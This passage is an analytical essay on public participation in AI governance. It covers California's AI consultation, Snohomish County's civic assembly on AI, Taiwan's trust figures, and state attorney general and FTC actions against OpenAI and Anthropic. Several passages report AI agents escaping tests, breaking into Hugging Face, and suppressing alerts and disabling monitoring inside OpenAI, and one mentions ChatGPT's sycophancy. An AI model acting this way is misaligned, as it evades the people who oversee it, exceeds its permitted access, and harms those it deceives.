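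The argument that states are closer to their citizens is weaker for frontier AI than for other subjects. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is as dangerous in Ohio as in California, so California has few local needs to tailor its law to. About 88% of Americans live outside California and cannot vote for its legislators, yet a Californian order to halt a model's training would affect them all. More of the people affected by a federal law could vote for the legislators who passed it.

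The current alternative to California's laws, however, is a voluntary accord that no voter had a say in. State legislators publish their bills, hold hearings and vote under their own names. Californians can also propose laws themselves. In January 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office reviewed a proposed ballot measure for a state commission to regulate frontier AI companies, although such proposals need hundreds of thousands of signatures to reach the ballot.

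Even so, the 2026 election for governor gave voters little chance to choose between policies on AI safety. On the day of Newsom's September order, neither Becerra nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, would commit to its main requirements, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). Becerra did not firmly promise independent verification and "real shutdown authority" until about two weeks after the polls closed.

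## Asking residents directly in California and Snohomish County

Officials can also ask residents about AI without waiting for an election. On 7 May 2026, California invited everyone in the state to describe how AI was affecting their work and what the government should do about it. On 2 May, a group of residents in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, had begun three weekends of meetings to advise the county on its own use of AI.

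### How a deliberative forum works

Snohomish County held a deliberative forum, which Americans often call a civic assembly. Organisers vary the details, but a forum usually goes through these steps:

1. **Recruitment.** Organisers send invitations to thousands of households at random.
2. **Balancing.** From the people who accept, they draw a group that resembles the population in age, sex, neighbourhood and other characteristics.
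3. **Briefing.** Members hear from experts and question them. The experts should include people who disagree with one another.
4. **Discussion.** Facilitators lead small groups and try to stop a few confident people from doing all the talking.
5. **Voting.** Members draft recommendations and vote on them, often with a threshold well above half.
6. **Reply.** Officials announce which recommendations they accept and why they reject the others.

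A forum differs from both an opinion poll and an open sign-up, in which anyone can take part.

| | Opinion poll | Open sign-up | Deliberative forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | A random sample | Anyone who hears of it and is interested | A balanced group of people who accepted a random invitation |
| What they do | Answer questions for a few minutes | Write as much or as little as they like | Learn, discuss and vote over several days |
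| What officials learn | What the public thinks now | What the keenest or most worried people think | What the public might think if it knew more |

By the end of a forum, its members know much more about the subject than other residents do. If they recommend something unpopular, officials have to choose between well-informed advice and the opinion of most voters.

A Deliberative Poll is a forum designed to show how much people change their minds. Organisers survey a representative sample, invite the same people to discuss the subject with experts and policymakers, and then repeat the survey. James Fishkin of Stanford University pioneered the method, and his team has directed more than 120 of these polls, according to the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *California Considers*.

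### California's questionnaire and live discussions

California's Office of Data and Innovation runs Engaged California, an online programme that began in February 2025. Its third project, on AI and work, was the first open to the whole state. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, anyone could fill in a questionnaire, and later in the summer a smaller group "reflective of the California workforce" would discuss the ideas in live forums. Staff would choose this group by lottery from people who had filled in the questionnaire and wanted to join, according to the Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you*.

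After the questionnaire closed on 2 July, Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026) announced that small groups were meeting for the live discussions. Engaged California's summary of the results, *What we heard*, lists surveys and live discussions as its sources and gives a total of over 2,700 participants. It mentions efforts to reach diverse groups across the state, but doesn't break the total down by age, job or region, or show how many people joined the discussions.

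The problem is that California's participants selected themselves, not that there were too few of them. They chose to visit a government website and write about AI, which illustrators who have lost work to AI are more likely to do than plumbers who have never used it. The AP-NORC Center questioned only 2,140 adults to measure opinion in the whole country, but it chose them at random.

A lottery among volunteers can produce a group with the right proportions of nurses, farm workers and programmers, but all of them will still be people who wanted to talk about AI. California could have reached others by mailing invitations to random addresses, as Snohomish County did.

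Newsom announced the final report on 13 October. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three most popular themes:

- making AI companies answer for any damage they do
- limiting what AI's use of energy, water and other resources costs residents and nature
- deciding which uses of AI are safe enough to allow, and on what terms

One participant wanted companies to test models for bias before releasing them, and another wanted the state to make companies "open up their black box".

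The organisers don't seem to have chosen questions to get the answers they wanted, at least not in an obvious way, although critics of such exercises often suspect this. The state asked about work and the economy, yet none of the three leading themes is specifically about jobs. Participants apparently used the questionnaire to complain about how companies behave.

The themes also plausibly reflect the views of Californians in general. TechEquity's *2025 California AI Compass* (2025) reports that 70% of Californians wanted the government to set safeguards to prevent the most common harms from AI. TechEquity campaigns for such rules, so its choice of questions may have raised the figure, but national polls also find support for safeguards.

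The consultation's slowness was a bigger problem. Hugging Face announced the break-in to its systems on 16 July, two weeks after the questionnaire closed, so none of the written answers could take it into account. By the time the report appeared, three months after the break-in, Newsom had already ordered officials to prepare stronger safety laws. A state can't run a five-month consultation each time a model escapes from a test, but it could keep a standing group of residents who already know the basics and could meet within a week or two.

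### Whether the findings reached policy

The Office of Data and Innovation promised that the questionnaire was "not just another comment box that disappears into the void". The promise had some support in an executive order of 21 May, in which Newsom told state agencies to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable", but that qualification makes it easy for agencies to justify ignoring them.

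The main AI policies of the autumn are hard to trace to the residents' report. Governor Newsom's order on stronger safety laws came almost a month before the report, and he announced the worker protections on 30 September, two weeks before it. Officials may have seen the residents' answers before publication, but lawmakers had written the worker protections well before the report was ready.

The proposals of 18 November came after the report and match two of its themes, accountability and safety rules. But the Governor of California credited them to four experts and the state's emergency office, who had started work in September. This group would probably have recommended outside testing and shutdown powers even if no resident had filled in the questionnaire.

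Two months is a short time to change a law, so it's too early to call the exercise a failure. The state could make the exercise's influence easier to judge by listing each recommendation with the responsible agency and its response. Participants who asked for transparency about data centres could then check whether anyone was working on it.

### What followed the two earlier pilots

The first pilot consulted survivors of the January 2025 Los Angeles wildfires on how to rebuild. Nearly 8,000 people had signed up by that July, according to the Governor of California (2025). Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans* reports that experts used generative AI to turn 1,289 comments into 19 policy options, and that participants cast 3,977 votes on them. That averages about 209 votes per option, which suggests that far fewer people voted than signed up.

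Burying power lines got 92% support and came first in the resulting action plan, followed by better water systems for firefighting. The plan lists what officials were doing about each priority. Most people who commented to the federal government on AI never got that much of a response. But some of the actions listed were not responses to the vote. For example, Newsom signed the order to speed up burying power lines in March 2025, when participants were just starting to comment and months before they voted.

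Weinberg (2025), in *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, nevertheless writes that residents' input "translates directly into coordinated action", a stronger claim than the dates support. Weinberg belongs to Carnegie California, which helped design the programme, but acknowledges that the pilot needed more representative participants, payment for their time, better background material and clearer evidence of how officials had used participants' ideas. Short written exchanges were also a poor way to settle difficult trade-offs, so the AI round included live discussions.

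In the second pilot, more than 1,450 state employees sent in over 2,500 ideas for making the government more efficient. The state was already acting on some of them, such as sharing data between agencies and hiring people faster, according to a San Francisco Chronicle column by an unpaid adviser to the programme. This is a better record, but the governor's own staff could make these changes. Holding AI companies accountable is much harder because they can lobby, sue or ask Congress to override the state.

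When it launched the AI round, the governor's office argued that the number of contributions in both pilots showed that people invest in a process "when people feel genuinely heard". The number of contributions can't show that, because thousands of people also wrote angrily to the White House about AI and copyright, and few of them can have felt heard.

### From Newsom's project to a permanent programme

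Engaged California depended heavily on one politician. Zócalo Public Square's *Lessons of a Small, New Democracy Tool*, another column by an unpaid adviser, describes how officials changed the first pilot's topic from social media rules for young people to the fires a few weeks before the launch. The switch was sensible, but it shows that officials controlled the agenda. The columnist also doubted that the programme could survive as one politician's project.

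Legislators had similar worries. In *AB 2103* (2026), its analysis of a bill to put the programme into law, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that a new administration could otherwise cut or abolish the programme. As first written, the bill would have let the director of the Office of Data and Innovation choose the topics, the participants and which recommendations to carry out. The committee proposed that the director share this power.

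CalMatters' *AB 2103* (2026) gives the text that became law in September. From January 2027:

- **Topics.** The leader of either house of the legislature can choose a topic, and so can the secretary of the Government Operations Agency, whom the governor appoints.
- **Outside money.** Charities and other organisations can help pay for the programme, but those that do can't help choose the topic or take part in the deliberation.
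- **Follow-up.** The office must report every year on whether officials carried out earlier recommendations and whether doing so helped.

The yearly report is the most valuable of these changes, because officials who ignore advice will at least have to admit it. But it goes to the chair of a legislative budget committee, and the people who gave the advice may never see it.

The law doesn't guarantee any more forums. The office can hold one only if the legislature provides money for the programme, another state body pays, or the governor has proclaimed an emergency. Residents can't put a topic on the agenda themselves, so legislative leaders and the governor's staff can avoid hearing what people think of a particular AI company by choosing another subject.

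Putting the programme into law may also help it survive suspicion that it serves Newsom's ambitions. Californians who dislike Newsom could reasonably wonder whether a report that praised his policies reflected residents' opinions or his own. The same report would be more convincing if a Republican legislator had helped choose the question.

### Snohomish County's civic assembly

Snohomish County's assembly had the advantage of bipartisan sponsorship from the start. Republican Nate Nehring and Democrat Jared Mead, both members of the county council, sponsored it after local journalists reported in 2025 that city staff in Washington state were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy.

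The county asked how its own staff should use AI, which is a very different question from how OpenAI or Anthropic should build it. A county can decide whether to buy a chatbot, but it can't test an unreleased model for its ability to help with biological weapons. The assembly is therefore good evidence that ordinary people can handle a technical subject, but only indirect evidence about involving them in decisions on frontier AI.

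Civic Genius, part of the nonprofit National Civic League, ran the assembly. It mailed 15,000 invitations and delivered about 250 more through social services, partly to reach people without a permanent address, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. The organisers then chose a balanced group from those who replied. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that members received $500 each and free childcare. The $500 works out to roughly $12.50 an hour for about 40 hours of work.

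Accounts differ on how many people took part. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* give 40. KNKX and Sanford (2026), in *Cascade PBS reporting prompts “Civic Assembly” in Snohomish County*, say 29. The lower figure is probably right. One proposal got 79% of the vote, which matches 23 votes out of 29, but no whole number of votes out of 40 rounds to 79%. New America's total of "more than 1,000 hours" of work also fits 29 people better. The organisers had planned for about 40 participants, so some may have dropped out.

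Members learned that the county already used AI for many purposes, including a tool that suggests questions for emergency operators to ask callers. One member, Hillary Moralez, was frustrated that officials had made so many decisions about AI without consulting residents. Members heard from law and technology professors, company executives and Erna Solberg, a former prime minister of Norway. They also acted out scenes, including one in which a caller having a heart attack tries to get help from an AI operator that is slow to understand.

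The organisers' control of the agenda caused more friction in Snohomish County than in California. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, complained that facilitators dismissed concerns about data centres and the environment. The director of Civic Genius replied that they had to concentrate on what the county controls. This was a fair reason, but it excluded a subject that members cared about. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the organisers eventually agreed to add them to the final report as an appendix.

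No county employees spoke to the assembly, although Nehring had suggested inviting staff from the IT department. The county executive's office kept employees away to protect the assembly's independence. Letting them answer questions in public for an hour would have been better, since members were writing rules for people they never met. Any national forum on frontier AI would face a harder choice, because its members would need to question the companies, which know the most about the models and have the most to gain from persuading members.

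In June the members approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, each with at least 80% support. They recommended that:

- people, rather than AI, make all final decisions
- staff disclose when they use AI to answer a resident's email
- the county tell people whenever they are dealing with an AI system
- residents have legal recourse if their data leaks
- a human oversight board of independent experts, residents and county employees review the county's AI systems

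A high threshold protects the assembly from the charge that a bare majority pushed its views through, but it also gives a small minority a veto. The proposal that got 79% was that the county should use AI to help employees and not to replace whole departments or types of job. If all 29 members voted, it failed by one vote. It went into the report only as an idea with "broad support".

### The county's response

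The council had agreed in advance to receive and reply to the recommendations, and members presented their report on 8 July. Councilmembers told KNKX they would consider turning the ideas into law. Mead expected some of the proposals to be "crazy and unimplementable" and others to be ideas officials could never have thought of.

The promise was only to respond, and no council member committed to adopting the assembly's 35 recommendations. It is unclear whether the county has adopted any of them. New America's announcement of a public discussion on 2 November, almost four months after the presentation, describes the recommendations but mentions no decision by the county.

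The delay is not unusual for a local government, and some of the proposals would require money or new contracts. But the Irish experiment on ignored forums suggests that much depends on the county's answer. Disclosing that AI wrote an email would cost the county almost nothing, and adopting that recommendation first would quickly show members that someone had read their report.

### What is known about participants' trust

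The published accounts of both projects contain little evidence on trust. California's summary gives residents' views on AI but no measure of their trust in the state before and after they took part. The evidence from Snohomish County consists of members' remarks. On the last day, some told KNKX that they still doubted the county would take their work seriously, while others were optimistic.

Theo Moriarty, a middle school teacher and one of the hopeful members, said that Americans have little trust in government and corporations, "especially government and corporations working together", and thought that assemblies like this could help build trust. Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for more direct democracy, suggests that the members' comments show that trust grew. In the comments it quotes, members talk about putting humanity before technology and being part of something historic,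 but they don't mention trust.

There is better evidence from forums on other subjects. In 2019, about 500 American voters spent a weekend in Dallas at a Deliberative Poll on immigration, health care and other national issues. The share who thought American democracy was working well rose from 30% to 60%. But participants gave their second answers at the end of an unusually friendly weekend, and satisfaction with democracy differs from trust in the officials who receive a forum's advice.

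California at least has a baseline for residents who didn't take part. In TechEquity's 2025 survey, 35% of Californians trusted the state government to control AI and 59% did not. For the federal government, the figures were 32% and 64%. Engaged California could repeat these questions after a future round.

### Did digital participation transform trust in Taiwan?

California modelled its programme on Taiwan's, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, advised it. Supporters of online participation often repeat Tang's account of what happened in Taiwan. In one version, Tang says trust in the government rose from 9% in 2014 to over 70% by 2020 because officials "kept listening" and kept publishing their work.

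vTaiwan is a process in which citizens, officials and companies discuss new rules online and in meetings. It grew out of the Sunflower Movement of 2014, when students occupied parliament over a trade agreement with China.

The figures don't measure the same thing. The 9% was President Ma Ying-jeou's approval rating during the protests, as Tang explains elsewhere, not a measure of trust in the government as a whole. The later figure is from the presidency of Tsai Ing-wen, who belonged to a different party.

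The dates are also inconsistent. In another account, Tang says trust was 20% in 2018, took almost eight years to reach 60%, and was almost 70% when Tsai left office in 2024. If trust was 20% in 2018 and over 70% in 2020, most of the rise happened in two years, long after vTaiwan began. Tsai's ratings had also fallen steeply between 2016 and 2018, while the digital consultations continued.

Several other events could explain most of the rise:

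- **A change of president.** Voters replaced an exceptionally unpopular leader's party in 2016, and almost any successor would have looked better than 9%.
- **The pandemic.** Taiwan recorded only seven deaths from COVID-19 in 2020, when much of the world was in lockdown.
- **Pressure from China.** Beijing's treatment of the Hong Kong protests in 2019 rallied many Taiwanese behind a president who resisted it.

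vTaiwan was also too limited to have changed so many minds on its own. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, it favours educated people who are comfortable with technology, deals mainly with digital policy, and can't make the government discuss a subject. For approval to rise from 9% to 70%, 61 in every 100 adults would have to change their answer, and most of them probably never took part.

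Digital participation may still have helped. Officials who were used to publishing data and answering questions may have handled the pandemic better, and people may have trusted them more as a result. But the foundation thinks other countries could not simply copy Taiwan's mix of common sense, protest culture and trust in authorities. If Taiwanese people already trusted the authorities enough to take part, that trust was partly why the programme succeeded, though the success may also have increased it.

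## State attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission and AI companies

Some officials who talk to AI companies can also take them to court. In 2025, state attorneys general negotiated with OpenAI over its structure, and two of them started a task force with the company. By mid-November 2026, at least ten states had sued OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic.

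### What an attorney general can do

An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer. Every state has a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, and the law firm Kelley Drye expects states to look for creative ways to use these laws against AI companies (*State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force*). Attorneys general can subpoena documents before they sue, then ask a court for penalties, refunds and changes to a product. They also supervise charities, which matters for OpenAI because a nonprofit controls it. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, so residents there can vote against one they think is too soft or too harsh on AI companies. The job is also a common route to the governor's office, which gives attorneys general a reason to look for popular cases.

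### The task force with OpenAI and Microsoft

On 13 November 2025, Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, a Democrat, and Derek Brown of Utah, a Republican, launched an AI task force with OpenAI and Microsoft. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown Launch Nationwide Bipartisan AI Task Force* (2025) gives its three aims:

- to identify new problems with AI, with help from law enforcement, experts and others
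- to develop basic safeguards that AI developers should follow, especially to protect children
- to create a standing forum where attorneys general can follow developments and coordinate their responses

The Attorney General Alliance helps run the national task force. Crowell & Moring's *Bipartisan State Attorneys General and Industry Leaders Launch National Task Force* (2025) describes the alliance as a bipartisan nonprofit where attorneys general discuss policy and enforcement.

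Companies can ignore the safeguards without penalty. Duffy reports in *OpenAI and Microsoft team up with state law enforcers* that Jackson thought the group would still differ from "a group of think tanks coming together" because it could help states take joint legal action. That is a good argument for holding such talks with law enforcers, since a company loses little by rejecting a think tank's advice but may be sued if it rejects the advice of many attorneys general.

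The task force's founders expected other states and companies to join, but a year later it does not appear to have named any new members or published any safeguards. It may have met often and changed how companies protect children, but outsiders can't tell. Publishing a membership list and minutes, as the manuals on public-private dialogue recommend, would take little effort and let the public check.

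In September 2026, Jackson went further and joined 25 other attorneys general in urging Congress to regulate AI (Eastwood, 2026, *A.G. Jackson Urges Congress To Establish Federal AI Regulations*). The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) lists their demands, which include federal oversight of safety testing and government investigations of incidents, with the findings made public. They also wanted the people who make critical safety decisions to be free from pressure to maximise profit, which Delaware and California had tried to achieve at OpenAI a year earlier.

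### The negotiations over OpenAI's structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit meant to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. It later created a business under the nonprofit's control. In 2024 it planned to end that control, a change that would have made it easier to raise money. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also had authority because OpenAI has its headquarters and charitable assets there.

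Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, so Jennings was negotiating on behalf of all of humanity, the intended beneficiary of OpenAI's nonprofit. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she wanted safety to come before profit, and she wanted the nonprofit to stay in control and get a fair deal in both money and access to technology. Her office hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, so it did not have to rely on the company's valuation of the deal.

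OpenAI won approval for a new company that investors could own shares in, but gave up its plan to remove the nonprofit from control. Jennings credits that concession to pressure from herself and Bonta. Others were also applying pressure, including Elon Musk, who had sued, and a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations that petitioned Bonta in April 2025. The petitioners had no seat in the negotiations, but OpenAI answered them in detail in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), writing that the petition "advances serious misconceptions".

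Both states dropped their objections in late October 2025. Large sums depended on the outcome. In the deal with Microsoft that accompanied the restructuring, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing, according to Fortune (2025).

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, contains the conditions for California's approval. The table gives the main ones.

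| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Whether outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Yes, from corporate documents |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | Hardly, because it depends on the directors' reasons |
| Stopping a release | The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model even if it is within OpenAI's own risk limits | Only if someone announces a halt |
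| Separate directors | The committee's chair and, within a year, one more director serve only on the nonprofit's board | Yes |
| Public reports | The company reports on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | Yes, but the company writes the report |
| Meetings | Senior company staff are available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter | Not unless one side discloses them |
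| Warning | The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission, or to moving the headquarters out of California | Not unless one side discloses it |

### How California can enforce the conditions

Disputes over Bonta's agreement with OpenAI go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Bonta relied on OpenAI's information being accurate and reserved all his legal rights, so he could act if the company had misled him. He can also hire experts, at the nonprofit's expense, to review major changes. This arrangement is better than the White House accord, which no court can enforce.

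The memorandum still has weaknesses. It sets no penalty for breaking a condition. It covers only the two parties, so a resident who thinks OpenAI has broken it can probably only complain to Bonta. The safety committee can stop a model but does not have to, so OpenAI would not break the agreement even if the committee approved every model.

The clause on teenagers is especially vague. Delaware Black's *DE Attorney General Joins Scrutiny of OpenAI* reported that, during the review, both attorneys general had demanded answers about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents say ChatGPT gave him instructions for taking his own life. The memorandum says only that OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", a commitment that almost any measure would satisfy.

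### What critics found lacking

A year after the agreement, critics published *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that grades the company's compliance. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The second of the two who do not, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline.

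The overlap is a serious flaw. A nonprofit can't restrain a company very well if nearly the same people run both, because directors who vote to delay a model for the nonprofit's sake must then explain the lost revenue to the company's investors. The memorandum's main remedy is annual training to remind these directors that their duties are to the mission, taught by the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers.

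The *OpenAI Report Card* also points out that OpenAI dissolved four safety teams in about two years, one of them shortly before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it doubts that the safety committee has enough staff. It goes too far in saying that the memorandum requires a properly staffed committee, because the text only requires the company to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs. It's a pity that Jennings and Bonta didn't specify a minimum number of full-time safety staff who report to the committee.

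### From negotiation to lawsuits

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, after two shootings in which the suspects had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning their crimes. OpenAI replied that its models had repeatedly encouraged the suspects to seek help, according to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026). On 12 June, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena for a coalition of 42 states. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that the coalition wanted records on advertising, health data, the treatment of minors, and ChatGPT's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI promised to respond "constructively". The Associated Press asked a dozen attorneys general for details, but none had replied by the time it published.

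The Hugging Face break-in brought a second wave of demands. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states had jointly demanded answers, and the Alabama Attorney General followed with a subpoena in August. On 14 October, eight states filed separate lawsuits. These mainly accused ChatGPT of harming children and deceiving adults, but also complained about OpenAI's rogue agents, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). On 2 November, Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring a year before, had also served a subpoena.

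Bonta sued two weeks later. His complaint names both the company and the nonprofit whose control of it he had worked to preserve. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the allegation is correct, it is the clearest evidence so far that a company will tell officials who can compel answers more than it tells the public.

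California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the state's unfair competition law. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, each would owe $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. But courts have some freedom in deciding what counts as a violation. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users whom the company had misled about safety, the penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

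OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents. But a case against one company can affect the others. The Associated Press notes that Meta agreed in August to protect children better on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, then quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures.

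### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Federal law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC enforces it. Before suing, the commission can issue a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that requires a company to hand over documents or requires its executives to testify. A company can contest the demand, but a court can order it to comply.

The FTC began its AI inquiry in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Investigators need to compare the marketing with the safeguards because a company deceives people if it advertises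 more safety than its engineers can deliver.

On 26 October the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. A spokesperson told Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but did not name them. The companies' answers to the FTC are confidential, as is usual in its investigations. But Anthropic publicly warned investors, in the document it filed to sell shares, that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. It also said it expected to keep receiving disproportionate scrutiny from the government.

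The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this law. It often negotiates a settlement that forbids certain conduct, and can seek fines if the company violates the settlement. The commission normally publishes a proposed settlement and accepts public comments for 30 days before making it final. Residents could therefore object to the terms, which they had no chance to do with the accord or OpenAI's memorandum.

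### What companies may stop saying

Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's publications against it. According to Boone, it cites the company's October disclosure that agents working inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as well as a research report on how more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at a rival company would now have good reason to advise against publishing anything similar.

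Laws against deception can discourage AI companies from making safety promises, because they punish companies for failing to keep such promises but not for declining to make them. The White House, by contrast, has spent three years collecting these promises.

Still, the loss from fewer voluntary disclosures may be modest if OpenAI was already leaving out two-thirds of its incidents before California sued. Lawmakers can also require companies to report incidents, as SB 53 does for some, so that failing to report is a violation too. Prosecutors could publicly offer lower penalties to companies that report an incident promptly and in full. Without such an offer, a company that discovers a minor break-in has good reason to consult its lawyers before telling the victim.

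### When enforcement looks political

OpenAI faces pressure from both parties. Seven of the eight states that sued it on 14 October have Republican attorneys general, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They sued less than three weeks before the midterm elections, so the suit looks partisan on its own. But Democrats in California and New York have pursued the company too, and the 26 attorneys general who wrote to Congress came from both parties. A voter who suspects one party's motives can find a similar complaint from the other.

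The federal inquiry has no such protection. President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members in March 2025, removing the people most likely to object to a politically motivated case. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the federal task force. Anthropic was still fighting the administration in court when the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives, on the same day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors.

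OpenAI received the same kind of document demand as Anthropic, and unnamed people elsewhere also have to testify. Anthropic's models had also been involved in real incidents. Curi therefore goes too far in writing that the focus on Anthropic appears to confirm the company's warning about disproportionate scrutiny. The timing is suspicious, but a fair investigation would have looked much the same from outside at this stage. The FTC could reduce suspicion by naming every company that received a demand and by publicly explaining any decision to close a case against one company while suing another for similar conduct.

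### Officials who get to know the companies

Attorneys general who meet a company regularly may come to like its staff, depend on its expertise, or hope for its support. In 2014, Eric Lipton reported in The New York Times that corporate lobbyists had courted state attorneys general with campaign donations and conversations at resorts, and had sometimes persuaded them to drop inquiries. The Attorney General Alliance, which helps run the AI task force, has also accepted sponsorship from companies.

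The OpenAI memorandum contains a subtler version of the problem. Its first condition is that the company will keep its headquarters in California, and its preamble praises the jobs and tax revenue OpenAI brings to the state. Californians benefit from those jobs, but the jobs have nothing to do with charity law or safety. An official who has just secured them has a reason to avoid angering the company, because it could leave.

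So far, close contact with AI companies has not prevented enforcement. Jennings and Bonta negotiated with OpenAI for about a year and investigated it within the following year, and Bonta sued. The meetings may have helped, because his staff could learn from them how the company worked. Neither North Carolina nor Utah is among the ten states known to have sued, but most other states haven't sued either, so this is very weak evidence that the task force has made its leaders reluctant to sue.

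Americans who worry that the government will do too little about AI would probably find a lawsuit more convincing than another joint announcement. No published survey experiment appears to have tested this. A useful experiment would tell one group of Californians only about the lawsuit, and tell a second group about both the lawsuit and the agreement between Bonta's office and OpenAI to meet every quarter. It would then test whether knowing about the meetings makes people see the lawsuit as better informed or less sincere.
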